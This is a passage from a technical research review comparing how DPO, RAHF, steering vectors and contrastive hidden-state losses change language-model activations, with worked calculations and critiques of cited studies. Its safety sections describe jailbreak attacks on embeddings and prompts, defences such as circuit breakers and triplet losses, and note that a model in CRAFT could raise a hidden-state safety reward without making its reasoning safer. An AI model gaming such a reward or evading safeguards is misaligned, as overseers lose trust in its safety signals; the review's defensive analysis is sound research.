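style direction = [(B − A) + (D − C)]/2

The most informative comparison in the table is between A, a plain correct answer, and D, a polished wrong one. A probe should score A higher if it has learned quality and D higher if it has learned style. If a language model writes the answers, it should rewrite all four, so that its writing habits don't distinguish some answers from others.

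The same directions could help to explain RAHF's results. Researchers could remove the style direction from every difference vector before training the final adapter:

v without style = v − (v · s)s

Here v is the difference vector and s is the style direction, scaled to length 1. If v is (0.3, −0.2) and s is (0.8, −0.6), then v · s is 0.36. Subtracting 0.36s from v leaves a remainder of (0.012, 0.016), about 6% of the original length, so nearly all of the difference would have been style. Real vectors will not separate so cleanly, and one direction is unlikely to cover every aspect of style. But if an adapter trained on the remainders, with the shifts rescaled to their original size, kept RAHF's lead over supervised fine-tuning in a length-controlled comparison, that would be good evidence that the difference captures more than style.

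## What does preference fine-tuning do to the same activations?

DPO changes hidden states only indirectly, through the weights. If DPO shifts them all in roughly the same direction, it does much of what RAHF trains a model to do, without first-stage models or difference vectors. If the shifts vary with the context, the two methods may change a model quite differently even when the resulting answers look alike.

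*Why Steering Works* (2026) writes weight changes and steering vectors in the same form. Take a layer that multiplies its input, h, by a weight matrix, W:

with steering: Wh + mv

with fine-tuning: (W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

Steering adds the same vector, mv, to every output, while fine-tuning adds ΔWh, which depends on the input. The two can still be very similar. If ΔW has rank 1, for example, ΔWh always lies along one line, and only its size and sign vary. How closely DPO resembles steering therefore depends on how many directions its shifts span and how much the shifts vary between inputs.

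### The argument that DPO learns a steering vector

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO mostly learns a single direction. They begin with one next token. The model's final matrix contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's output embedding, e. A token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state, h, with its embedding, so softmax gives:

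log p(token) = h · e − log Z

Z is the sum of exp(h · e) over the whole vocabulary. Two candidate tokens at the same position share h and Z, so log Z cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other:

log p(preferred token) − log p(non-preferred token) = h · v

Here v is the preferred token's embedding minus the non-preferred token's embedding.

For the question about the South African president, one answer might begin with "Cyril" and the other with "Jacob". Suppose their output embeddings are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), so their difference v is (0.5, −0.4). If h is (1.0, 0.5), the logit gap h·v is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and "Cyril" is e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as probable as "Jacob".

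The DPO loss for this pair of tokens is −log σ(β(h · v − c)), where c is the same gap in the reference model. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is:

gradient = −β × σ(−β(h · v − c)) × v

Everything before v is a single number, so the gradient lies along v for every prompt. With β = 1, the value Raina and colleagues used, the gradient at the start of training is −0.5v. A step of size 1 against it adds (0.25, −0.2) to h. This raises the gap to about 0.5 and makes "Cyril" 1.66 times as probable as "Jacob".

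The algebra is correct but not specific to DPO. In ordinary next-token training, the gradient is the average output embedding, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the embedding of the correct token. Pretraining therefore also pushes final hidden states along differences between output embeddings. Since most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the form of the gradient cannot show that DPO's changes are superficial.

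### One pair of tokens or many?

Jafari, Xue and Salim point out in *MetaSteer* (2026) that the identity covers one pair of tokens and does not by itself imply a common direction across examples. Another preference pair might favour "perhaps" over "obviously". If their embeddings are (0.7, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.3), v is (0.4, 0.5) and is at right angles to the first v. Moving the hidden state along one of these directions does not change the model's preference between the tokens in the other pair. A preference dataset contains many thousands of such token pairs.

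For whole responses, the identity is exact only where the two first differ. After that, the model computes the probability of "Ramaphosa" from text that contains "Cyril" and the probability of "Zuma" from text that contains "Jacob". Each response has its own hidden state and its own Z, so the Z terms no longer cancel.

The argument also applies only to the final hidden state, whereas RAHF changes layers 10 to 20 of 32. To reach layer 15, for example, the gradient passes back through 17 layers whose behaviour depends on the input, so the same pair of tokens can produce different gradients there for different prompts.

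Raina and colleagues tested the direction by computing the gradient at a grid of points around a hidden state, and found that the gradients were nearly parallel. The formula guarantees this for a fixed pair of tokens, so only a comparison across prompts can show whether DPO has a common direction.

### What D-STEER measured

Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations and on OASST1, a set of conversations with human ratings. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer hidden state from the DPO model's. They then averaged the differences across prompts to get one vector, v*. The cosine similarity between a single prompt's difference and v* was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96.

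They also broke the full set of shifts into independent directions and measured the size of each (its singular value). The second-largest value was typically less than a tenth of the largest, and they describe the overall change as effectively one-dimensional.

That fairly describes most of the shift, but not all of it. At a cosine of 0.94, about 88% of a shift's squared length lies along v*. No other direction can account for even 1% as much as v* does, so the remaining 12% must be spread over at least a dozen directions. Anything DPO does differently for each prompt would be in that remainder.

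Two further experiments tested what the direction does. In the first, the researchers added increasing multiples of v to the original model's hidden states. Alignment scores improved and toxicity fell up to a moderate strength, after which the answers drifted away from the reference responses. RAHF has a similar problem at an alpha of 10. In the second, they subtracted multiples of v* from the DPO model's hidden states, and at a strength of about 1 the model behaved almost like the original. The high cosines make this result likely, since subtracting v* returns each hidden state close to its value in the original model. Still, the result suggests that the remaining 12% matters little for the measured behaviour.

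The results are limited as evidence about preference in three ways. First, Raina and colleagues compared only one hidden state per prompt. If that is the state just before the answer begins, DPO may only have taught the model to open its answers in a particular way, and shifts later in the response could vary more. RAHF, by contrast, computes a separate difference at every response token. Second, they report no control, such as the same model fine-tuned on unrelated text, even though any fine-tuning might shift final hidden states by a large common amount. Third, they treat v* as a difference between output embeddings but do not report the cosine between the two, so the derivation and the measurements could concern different directions.

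### Behaviour and belief

The title of Raina and colleagues' paper says that preference methods teach models "to behave, not to believe". They argue that DPO nudges hidden states towards approved outputs and leaves the model's knowledge and concepts largely unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that preference fine-tuning changes a model's knowledge very little. Jafari and colleagues trained adapters on six models with the DPO loss, and MMLU scores changed by less than 0.6 points. But MMLU tests facts, and a model could change how it weighs honesty against politeness without forgetting any.

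Raina and colleagues' experiments support a claim about the geometry of DPO's changes much better than a claim about belief, which they did not test directly. They could have checked whether a linear probe for truth works equally well before and after DPO, or whether the model's stated principles stay the same when a question is reworded. The ease of reversing DPO is also weak evidence about belief, because subtracting the right vector would undo any change that shifts hidden states consistently, including one that altered what the model treats as true.

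### Comparing learned shifts with a steering direction

Jafari and colleagues designed MetaSteer to adapt its intervention to the context. It adds LoRA adapters to the four attention matrices in every layer and trains them with DPO on many concepts at once. One test item pairs a question about drawers for clothes with the concept of scientific terms related to research findings, so a good answer discusses drawers in the language of a research paper.

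The adapter's weights are the same for every input, but their effect depends on the input. Attention gives each pair of tokens a score, and changing the matrices that compute it changes the score by an amount that depends on both tokens. The same reasoning applies to LoRA adapters in general, including the one RAHF trains, although a low rank limits how varied the direct changes can be.

The researchers tested how closely MetaSteer's learned shifts resemble ordinary steering. For each of 150 concepts, they compared the average shift with a direction from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which subtracts average activations for undesired behaviour from those for desired behaviour. Averaged over six models, the cosine similarity between the two was higher for concepts that change the whole response, such as its language or output format, than for concepts that depend on context, such as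 how an argument is framed or how a discussion develops.

This is consistent with D-STEER because the two studies made different comparisons. Raina and colleagues compared individual shifts with their own average. Jafari and colleagues compared an average shift with a direction from another method, so a low cosine could mean that the concept has a fixed direction different from that one, as they acknowledge. Averaging over instructions also hides the variation between contexts that MetaSteer is meant to provide. Applying D-STEER's measurement to MetaSteer, one concept at a time, would show how large that variation is.

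General human preference probably includes both kinds of concept. DPO might handle format changes, such as using more lists, with a common shift and need something more flexible for the rest.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence that preferences need more than one direction, though it treats this evidence as suggestive. In its experiments, models learned one set of preferences after another through DPO, and the LoRA updates were nearly at right angles to one another in all four settings. However, unrelated updates with millions of parameters are nearly at right angles by default, and different weight changes can have similar effects on hidden states.

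### A middle-layer effect in a small Llama model

Neither the D-STEER derivation nor the MetaSteer comparison identifies the layers that matter. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for them in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with activation patching. This technique runs two models on the same text, copies one layer's hidden states from the first model into the second, and lets the second finish the computation. Chaudhury copied from Meta's instruction-tuned model into the base model and measured the change in this gap:

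log-probability of preferred response − log-probability of non-preferred response

The test used 80 preference pairs from Anthropic's data. Copying activations from the middle layers increased the gap most, while copying them from early or late layers had little effect. Copying random noise or the base model's own activations left the gap almost unchanged. When the two models' activations were mixed, the effect grew with the tuned model's share.

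Chaudhury also reports that the effect is low-rank. At layer 9, keeping only the four largest components of the tuned model's activations gave an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. However, these components were not computed from the difference between the tuned and base models. A few directions often dominate a model's activations whatever its training, so this is indirect evidence that the change is low-rank.

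Several details weaken the case for a middle-layer bottleneck:

- A regression that predicted each pair's gain from how far the activations had moved at each layer gave a non-zero coefficient only to layer 8. That coefficient was −0.18, so larger movement at layer 8 went with smaller gains. The method, LASSO, also tends to pick one of several similar predictors and set the rest to zero, so the zeros for neighbouring layers mean little.
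- If the patch replaces a layer's hidden states at every position, patching near the top should reproduce nearly the whole difference between the models, because few base layers remain to run. A weak effect there suggests that the middle-layer result partly reflects a mismatch between the two models.
- Copying base activations into the tuned model changed little. The tuned model's other layers can apparently still favour preferred responses, which fits a spread-out change better than a bottleneck.

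Length could also affect the measurements, because the gap sums log-probabilities over whole responses. If a patch lowered every token's log-probability by 2, a preferred response of 50 tokens would lose 100 and a non-preferred response of 80 tokens would lose 160. The gap would rise by 60 without any change in preference. The random-noise control makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since noise and real activations can disturb a model in different ways.

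Finally, this comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO, because the difference between the tuned model and the base model reflects everything Meta did after pretraining, including teaching the model to follow instructions. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it "DPO" in a figure.

### DPO and toxicity

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024; presented at EMNLP 2025) examines individual neurons in a model's feed-forward layers and finds a much more widespread effect. Each neuron computes one number from the hidden state, multiplies a vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Andrew Lee, one of the researchers, had earlier proposed with other colleagues that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by reducing the activation of a few neurons whose vectors point towards toxic words.

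To test this, they trained four models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They used a linear probe to find a toxicity direction and selected the 256 neurons whose vectors were closest to it. They then set only those neurons in the original model to their average values after DPO and measured the toxicity of its responses to 1,199 provocative prompts.

| Average toxicity (0 to 1) | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
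|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.278 |
| Toxicity direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.260 | 0.350 | 0.335 |

The 256 neurons account for 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest comes from small changes almost everywhere. DPO barely changed each neuron's vector, with a cosine of 0.99 between the vectors before and after, and it changed how strongly neurons fired by an average of between 0.7% in Llama and 17% in Mistral. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction, and the others wrote more.

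Yang and colleagues took the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO and sorted them into four groups, according to whether their vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations are normally positive or negative. Patching all four groups reproduced 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The figure can exceed 100% because the patch leaves out the neurons that contributed more to toxicity. The four groups contain about half of all the neurons and were chosen because their contribution fell, so the result confirms that the effect is widespread but doesn't explain it much more simply.

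A simple editing rule is more informative, because it needs no activations from a DPO model. The researchers changed the activations of the 55% of neurons most closely related to the toxicity direction by 1% each, lowering them for vectors that point towards toxicity and raising them for those that point away (and the reverse for negative activations). This matched DPO's toxicity score on Llama and beat it on the other three models, but it reduced language quality somewhat. On Llama, a measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

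Small changes across many neurons can add up to a shift along one direction. If 10,000 neurons each add 0.0001 along the same vector, the residual stream moves by 1 along that vector, though no single neuron contributes much. Yang and colleagues' finding about neurons is therefore compatible with D-STEER's finding about hidden states.

Subtracting the toxicity direction from the final hidden state tests the one-direction idea more directly. The subtraction achieved 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in Gemma, 70% in GPT-2 Medium, 63% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. One fixed direction can therefore reproduce much of DPO's effect, at least for a narrow behaviour such as toxicity. A direction averaged from DPO's activation shifts might do better than one from a probe. Toxicity may also need more than one direction. In a test of three toxic directions in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pointed towards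 toxicity on one and away from it on another.

### Six algorithms on three models

The studies so far mostly concern DPO. Sinha and colleagues compared it with five other preference methods: PPO and SimPO, which were covered earlier in this report, and ORPO, KTO and GRPO. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and uses no reference model. KTO learns from single responses labeled good or bad. GRPO scores each response against the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt. The researchers trained each of three chat models with each method, using LoRA and versions of UltraFeedback.

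They then measured how accurately a linear probe could pick the preferred response from the difference between two hidden states. For each model, they used 10,000 pairs and reported the layer with the highest accuracy.

| Training method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
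| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

KTO and GRPO made preference easier to read on all three models. DPO and ORPO made it harder on Llama and Qwen but had almost no effect on SmolLM3. PPO and SimPO changed very little.

If the DPO results hold up, they are hard to explain with a single steering vector. Adding the same vector to both hidden states would leave their difference, and therefore the probe's accuracy, unchanged:

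(h₁ + v) − (h₂ + v) = h₁ − h₂

DPO must have changed the two responses' hidden states by different amounts or in different directions. This does not refute D-STEER, because D-STEER measured the final layer, and the best layer for DPO was layer 13 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen.

To look for the cause, Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features for two models and show how each feature's direction differs between them. Every method preserved most of the original features. DPO rotated more of the shared features, while ORPO weakened many of them. But more than 90% of each crosscoder's features never became active, and for KTO and ORPO on Llama, the crosscoders explained 71% and 69% of the variation in the original model's activations, below the 75% minimum the researchers had set when choosing a design.

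The probe scores also call for caution. Sinha and colleagues do not say whether they kept each difference and its mirror image together when they split the data. If they did not, the leak that raised Kirin's first scores could have inflated every score in the table, by different amounts for different methods. The appendix gives the last token of the prompt as the source of the hidden states, but these would be identical for both responses, so the researchers presumably used the last token of each response.

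Differences in training could explain some of the pattern. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, and its MT-Bench score on Llama fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so its lower probe accuracy may reflect general damage to the model. PPO and SimPO may have preserved the original hidden states simply because they trained the models too lightly. The data also varied, since KTO used a version of UltraFeedback without pairs. But PPO and GRPO used the same version, so the data cannot explain why GRPO's accuracy on Llama was 10 points higher than PPO's.

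Higher probe accuracy did not mean better answers. On Llama, KTO raised probe accuracy by 11 points but left the MT-Bench score at 6.31, while DPO lowered probe accuracy by 4 points and scored 6.45. With 80 scored answers per model, a difference this small in MT-Bench scores could be due to chance.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal tests, so they cannot say whether the models use the information the probes found. Researchers could test this by patching activations, as Chaudhury and Yang did, or by using the residual competition maps in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), which link a preference to the causal effects of a model's components.

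### Where the studies agree

Across the studies, preference training mostly adjusts what a model already has. Neurons keep nearly the same vectors, most features remain, and knowledge scores barely change. Part of the effect is a shift in activations along directions that many inputs share, especially for broad changes such as less toxicity or a different format. None of the studies shows that one direction accounts for everything DPO does.

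The studies differ on which layers are most affected. Chaudhury found the strongest effect in the middle of the network, whereas Raina and colleagues found that the changes were most one-dimensional in layers 22 to 30 of 32, and Yang and colleagues found that toxicity fell most in later layers. These results may be compatible because they come from different measurements. A change can begin in the middle layers and become more uniform as later layers turn it into words. Yang and colleagues also note that their probe came from the final layer, which may exaggerate the role of nearby layers.

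DPO therefore probably produces some of the shift that RAHF trains directly, but none of these studies compared the two. An experiment could train DPO and RAHF from the same base model and record both shifts at every response token in layers 10 to 20. The methods would be making similar changes if the cosine between their shifts was high, and clearly higher than the cosine between either shift and the one from fine-tuning on unrelated text. The experiment could also remove the part of DPO's shift that is shared across tokens and measure how much of DPO's improvement remains. If most of the improvement remained, a single difference vector would be a poor substitute for DPO, and RAHF's use of a separate vector for each token would be easier to justify.

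## What happens when the contrastive loss acts on hidden states directly?

RAHF's contrastive loss compares output probabilities. Other researchers have applied a contrastive loss directly to hidden states, so that training pulls some together and pushes others apart. The largest reported gains come from safety research, where the labels are "safe" and "harmful" instead of "better" and "worse".

### The triplet loss

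In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) aimed to protect chat models from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. They built on circuit breakers, a 2024 method that moves a model's hidden states for harmful text away from their original positions. The later layers then receive unfamiliar input, and the model tends to produce nonsense instead of harmful help.

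Circuit breakers specify where harmful states should not be, but not where they should go. A triplet loss does both by comparing three vectors. The anchor is the hidden state that training adjusts, the positive is a vector it should approach, and the negative is one it should leave:

loss = max(0, distance to positive − distance to negative + margin)

The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin. Simko and colleagues use one triplet for harmful text and another for harmless text. The "adapted" model has a LoRA adapter, and the "original" model is a frozen copy without it.

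| Text | Anchor | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | adapted state | average adapted state for harmful texts in the batch | original state for the same text |
| Harmless | adapted state | original state for the same text | average adapted state for harmful texts in the batch |

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the margin is 2. For a harmful text, the original state is (3, −1), the adapted state is (3, 0) and the harmful average is (3, 4). The adapted state (the anchor) is 4 away from the harmful average (the positive) and 1 away from the original state (the negative), so the loss is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. If training moves the adapted state to (3, 3) and the average doesn't change, the distances become 1 and 4. The sum is then 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, and the loss is zero because it can't be negative.

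For a harmless text, suppose the original state is (1, 0) and the adapted state has drifted to (0, 0). The adapted state is 1 away from the original state, which is the positive, and 5 away from the harmful average, so the contrastive loss is zero. Small drifts can still change a model's answers, so the full loss also penalises changes in the output probabilities for harmless text.

RAHF sets a specific target for every token, whereas the triplet loss only requires hidden states to satisfy an inequality. No term in the triplet loss trains the model to write a good refusal. Simko and colleagues hope that grouping the harmful states together will produce uniform replies such as refusals, but they warn that the model may become incoherent, even on a harmless prompt that it mistakes for a harmful one. Incoherence may be an acceptable response to a dangerous request, but it would not improve an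 answer about vitamin D that is slightly too short.

### Hard negatives

In contrastive learning, a hard negative is a mismatched example that is easy to confuse with a match. Here, it is a harmful hidden state that resembles a harmless one. Chat models already refuse most plainly harmful requests, so the states these requests produce may reveal little about successful jailbreaks.

Simko and colleagues find harder cases by inserting a small linear module into a randomly chosen layer and training it to make harmful responses more likely. The model then produces hidden states like those a successful attack might cause, and these make up 30% of the harmful states in training. They replace the module with a new one every 30 steps, usually at a different layer, so that the defence cannot adapt to just one module.

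### Robustness and its cost

Simko and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples. They compared their method with circuit breakers and with RepBend, a related defence that also groups harmful states. Some attacks searched for text to add to a prompt. Others altered the model's input vectors directly, which requires access to its weights. Two automatic judges, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, decided whether an attack had succeeded. These are some of the results for Llama:

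| Defence | Text attack succeeds (HarmBench) | Vector attack succeeds (StrongREJECT) | Vector attack succeeds (HarmBench) | GSM8K maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 90.2% | 100% | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 29.3% | 90.2% | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 39.0% | 73.2% | 49.1 |
| Triplet | 0% | 12.2% | 65.9% | 74.3 |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 3.8% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 74.9 |

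The paper's introduction reports reductions "from 29% to 5%" for vector attacks and from 14% to 0% for text attacks. The starting figures are for a model defended with circuit breakers, not the undefended model. The final figures come from different versions of the method and different judges, and neither version achieves both. The vector attacks covered only 41 harmful behaviours, and hard negatives reduced successes from five to two, which is weak evidence that they help.

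The choice of judge matters even more. When HarmBench is the judge, vector attacks still succeed against the triplet defences about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. Simko and colleagues attribute this to HarmBench's tendency to judge a response by its opening, even if the rest is nonsense. This explanation is plausible for a defence that works by disrupting output, but it means the low attack success rates depend on counting a compliant opening followed by nonsense as a failed attack.

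The triplet method reduced general ability only slightly. Scores fell by at most about a point on GSM8K and at most 0.3 on the knowledge benchmark MMLU, while RepBend lost 26 points on GSM8K. However, none of the general benchmarks tests harmless requests that sound dangerous, where this kind of defence seems most likely to fail. Mistral remained much more vulnerable than Llama, and the triplet method was only slightly better than circuit breakers on Mistral.

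Surprisingly, removing the term that pushes harmless states away from the harmful average lowered the success rate of vector attacks from 12.2% with the full loss to 7.3%, as scored by StrongREJECT. Removing the grouping of harmful states as well raised the rate to 22.0%. On these few behaviours, grouping the harmful states seems to have mattered more than separating them from the harmless ones.

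### CRAFT: rewards from hidden states

Reasoning models can write harmful material in their chain of reasoning even when their final answer is a proper refusal. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with CRAFT, a method that first trains with a contrastive objective on hidden states and then uses the result to reward the model in reinforcement learning.

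The training data contain reasoning traces with the labels "safe", "unsafe" and "rethink", the last for unclear cases. CRAFT takes the hidden state of the final reasoning token, maps it to a vector z of length 1, and keeps a running centre for each class. The main contrastive term is a triplet loss that uses similarities instead of distances:

loss = max(0, margin − z · safe centre + z · unsafe centre)

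As printed, this formula does not depend on the trace's label, so it would pull unsafe traces towards the safe centre too. Luo and colleagues presumably reverse it for unsafe traces. Other terms draw rethink traces to their own centre, bring together two altered versions of the same trace, and train a small "safety head" to turn z into a probability that the trace is safe.

The reinforcement-learning stage uses GRPO with a weighted sum of three rewards:

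hidden-state reward = α cos(z, safe centre) − β cos(z, unsafe centre) + γ cos(z, rethink centre)

text reward = 2 × P(answer is safe) − 1

consistency reward = 1 − |P(safe) from the hidden state − P(safe) from the answer|

Suppose a refusal has a 0.95 probability of being safe, but the safety head assigns the reasoning only a 0.30 probability of being safe. The text reward is 0.90 and the consistency reward is 0.35. If the safety head's probability rises to 0.90, the consistency reward rises to 0.95. Unsafe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer would also be consistent, so this reward works only alongside the others.

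The model could also get a higher reward by shifting its hidden state so that the safety head scores it as safe, while writing the same reasoning. Luo and colleagues prove that their rewards rule out safe answers with unsafe reasoning, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the hidden state can move without changing the output at all. The proof therefore shows that the two safety scores will agree, but only experiments can show whether the written reasoning becomes safer.

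### Checking CRAFT's reported gains

Luo and colleagues report relative reductions of 82.1% in unsafe scores for reasoning and 89.6% for final responses. The averages below cover two models and two jailbreak benchmarks. IPO, the strongest competitor, trains on preference pairs in which a safer step replaces an unsafe one.

| Average unsafe score | Base models | IPO | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.655 | 0.145 | 0.117 |
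| Final response | 0.436 | 0.069 | 0.044 |

For reasoning, (0.655 − 0.117)/0.655 gives the reported 82.1%. For final responses, the same calculation gives 89.9%, and averaging the four separate reductions gives 89.7%, both close to the reported 89.6%. The absolute reductions are 0.54 for reasoning and 0.39 for final responses. IPO already achieves relative reductions of 78% and 84%, respectively, without a contrastive loss on hidden states, so CRAFT's advantage over the best alternative is much smaller than the headline reductions.

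StrongREJECT supplies both the text reward in training and the test score for final responses, which could inflate the result. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated one benchmark with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier not used in the reward. Measured with LlamaGuard, the reductions were 85% for reasoning and 93% for responses, so CRAFT did not merely learn to score well on StrongREJECT.

They also tested CRAFT on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with parts of the method removed. The average unsafe score was 0.524 for the base model, 0.099 for full CRAFT, and 0.423 without the contrastive stage, which leaves only the text reward. This suggests that the hidden-state objective contributes a great deal, but the text-only run looks weak. Although it optimised final responses directly against StrongREJECT's score, it lowered that score only from 0.429 to 0.312 on the StrongREJECT benchmark. Longer training might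 have narrowed the gap between the text-only run and full CRAFT.

Average scores on mathematics and code rose by 3 to 4 points. Luo and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the hidden-state mechanism, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

### Contrastive terms in reward models

Reward models learn from ordinary preference pairs, so they are closer to RAHF's problem. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), another Fudan group found that a reward model's hidden states for preferred and non-preferred responses overlapped heavily. They added a contrastive term with weight β:

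total loss = reward loss + β × contrastive loss

They tried two contrastive terms, SimCSE and SwAV. SimCSE runs the same text through the model twice with different random parts of the network switched off. It pulls the two resulting vectors together and pushes them away from the vectors for every other text in the batch. SwAV sorts vectors into clusters and trains the model to predict the cluster of one version of a text from the vector of another version.

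Neither term uses the preference label. SimCSE pushes two preferred responses apart just as it pushes a preferred response away from a non-preferred one, so only the reward loss teaches the model which response is preferred. Wang and colleagues also applied both terms to the differences between the two responses' vectors, but SimCSE on the responses themselves worked best overall. Reinforcement learning became steadier, and GPT-4 rated the resulting models slightly higher. Their evidence that the overlap shrank is a t-SNE plot, which cannot reliably show separation.

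*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) does use the preference labels. Its contrastive loss makes the hidden states of two tokens in the preferred response more similar, and makes the hidden states of two tokens from different responses, one preferred and one rejected, less similar. The reward model trains on this loss and the usual preference loss together.

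On pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one wrong, the method raised AUROC by up to 0.09. AUROC measures how well rewards separate correct from incorrect solutions, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations, accuracy rose only from 68.2% to 70.5%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but one would expect a smaller gain when labels record people's preferences instead of a checkable fact.

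### LEGEND: using a safety direction to set the margin

A preference label records which response is better, but not by how much. *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of the difference from hidden states. Its loss still acts on the reward model's scores, so it does not train the hidden states to separate.

They start with harmful questions and pair each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They subtract the harmful answer's final hidden state from the refusal's, average the differences over all the questions, and scale the result to length 1 to get the safety direction. For each pair in a preference dataset, they project the difference between the two responses onto this direction. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), a difference of (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, and a difference of (1, −0.5) has one of 0.2.

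LEGEND sorts the projections into ten groups of equal size and assigns margins from 0.1 to 1.0. The reward model then trains on:

loss = −log σ(reward of preferred − reward of non-preferred − margin)

If the preferred response's reward is 1.0 higher than the rejected one's, the loss is 0.34 with a margin of 0.1 and 0.69 with a margin of 1.0. Pairs that seem to differ more in safety have larger margins, so training pushes harder to widen their reward gap.

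Across four reward models, accuracy at picking the more harmless response rose by an average of 2.1 points on one dataset and 2.3 on another. Averaging the judgments of three separately trained reward models gave similar gains of 1.9 and 2.6. LEGEND took 23 minutes to label the first dataset, while training three 7-billion-parameter reward models to do so took 276 minutes. A single small reward model took 25 minutes, so LEGEND was much faster only when compared with the three larger models.

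The gains also depend on the model that supplies the hidden states. When the direction came from Llama-2-13B instead of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, average accuracy on the second dataset was 59.5%, compared with 59.6% without margins. Because every safe example is a refusal, the direction may partly measure refusal instead of safety. In the cases Feng and colleagues inspected where LEGEND did worse, its reward model had picked harmless responses that were irrelevant to the question.

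### "Safe" and "harmful" are easier labels than "better" and "worse"

Whether a response is harmful depends mostly on its text and context, but whether it is "worse" also depends on the response it is compared with. The vitamin D answer that scored 4 beats one answer and loses to two others, so a loss with one centre for preferred responses and another for non-preferred ones would pull its hidden state toward both centres. Comparing responses only within each pair avoids this conflict, but then the loss cannot gather all the "worse" responses in one place the way the triplet defence gathers harmful ones.

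Preference labels are also noisier. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. When they trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, the models' average score contradicted the human label in about a quarter of the pairs. In one of their examples of a strong preference, the preferred response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one provides an address, so a contrastive loss has an obvious difference to work with. In an ambiguous example, a user wants a running routine and both responses ask what kind, which leaves the loss almost no difference to use.

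*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* reports that training on examples of compliance and refusal separates safe from harmful prompts in the hidden states more strongly than training on standard preference data. In *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), alignment methods with no loss on hidden states also widened the gap between safe and harmful prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A wider gap after training is therefore weak evidence that such a loss was necessary.

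Even a clear separation between hidden states can rest on shallow cues. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that detect harmful prompts from hidden states. The classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". Their accuracy also dropped severely on unfamiliar data, whichever layer the states came from.

Safety labels have less of an advantage when safety is a matter of degree. Feng and colleagues' reward models picked the more harmless of two responses with only 54% to 74% accuracy, even with LEGEND's margins. CRAFT's intermediate class, rethink, provides similar evidence. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the safe and unsafe centres are 42 units apart, but the rethink centre is 64 from the safe one and 54 from the unsafe one. These distances put it about 53 units off the line between them. Unclear cases evidently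 differ from clear ones in ways that a single scale from safe to unsafe does not capture.

For preferences outside safety, *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* learns small changes to the hidden states of a few model components and reports results competitive with DPO on sentiment, summaries and answers that follow a supplied text. But its loss, like DPO's, compares the scores of two responses, not their hidden states. A direct test of the triplet approach would use it to train a model on UltraFeedback pairs of similar length, with the loss comparing responses only within each pair, and then compare the model's answers with those of models trained with DPO and RAHF.

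## Can steering vectors from preference pairs match DPO?

Developers can adjust a steering vector's strength, switch it off or swap it for another without retraining the model. Several groups have built steering vectors, or more flexible changes to activations, from the kind of preference pairs that DPO uses. Steering often scores higher than DPO with a few hundred pairs, but DPO usually matches or beats it with thousands, although few studies have compared the two methods fairly.

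### PaLRS: averaging the difference

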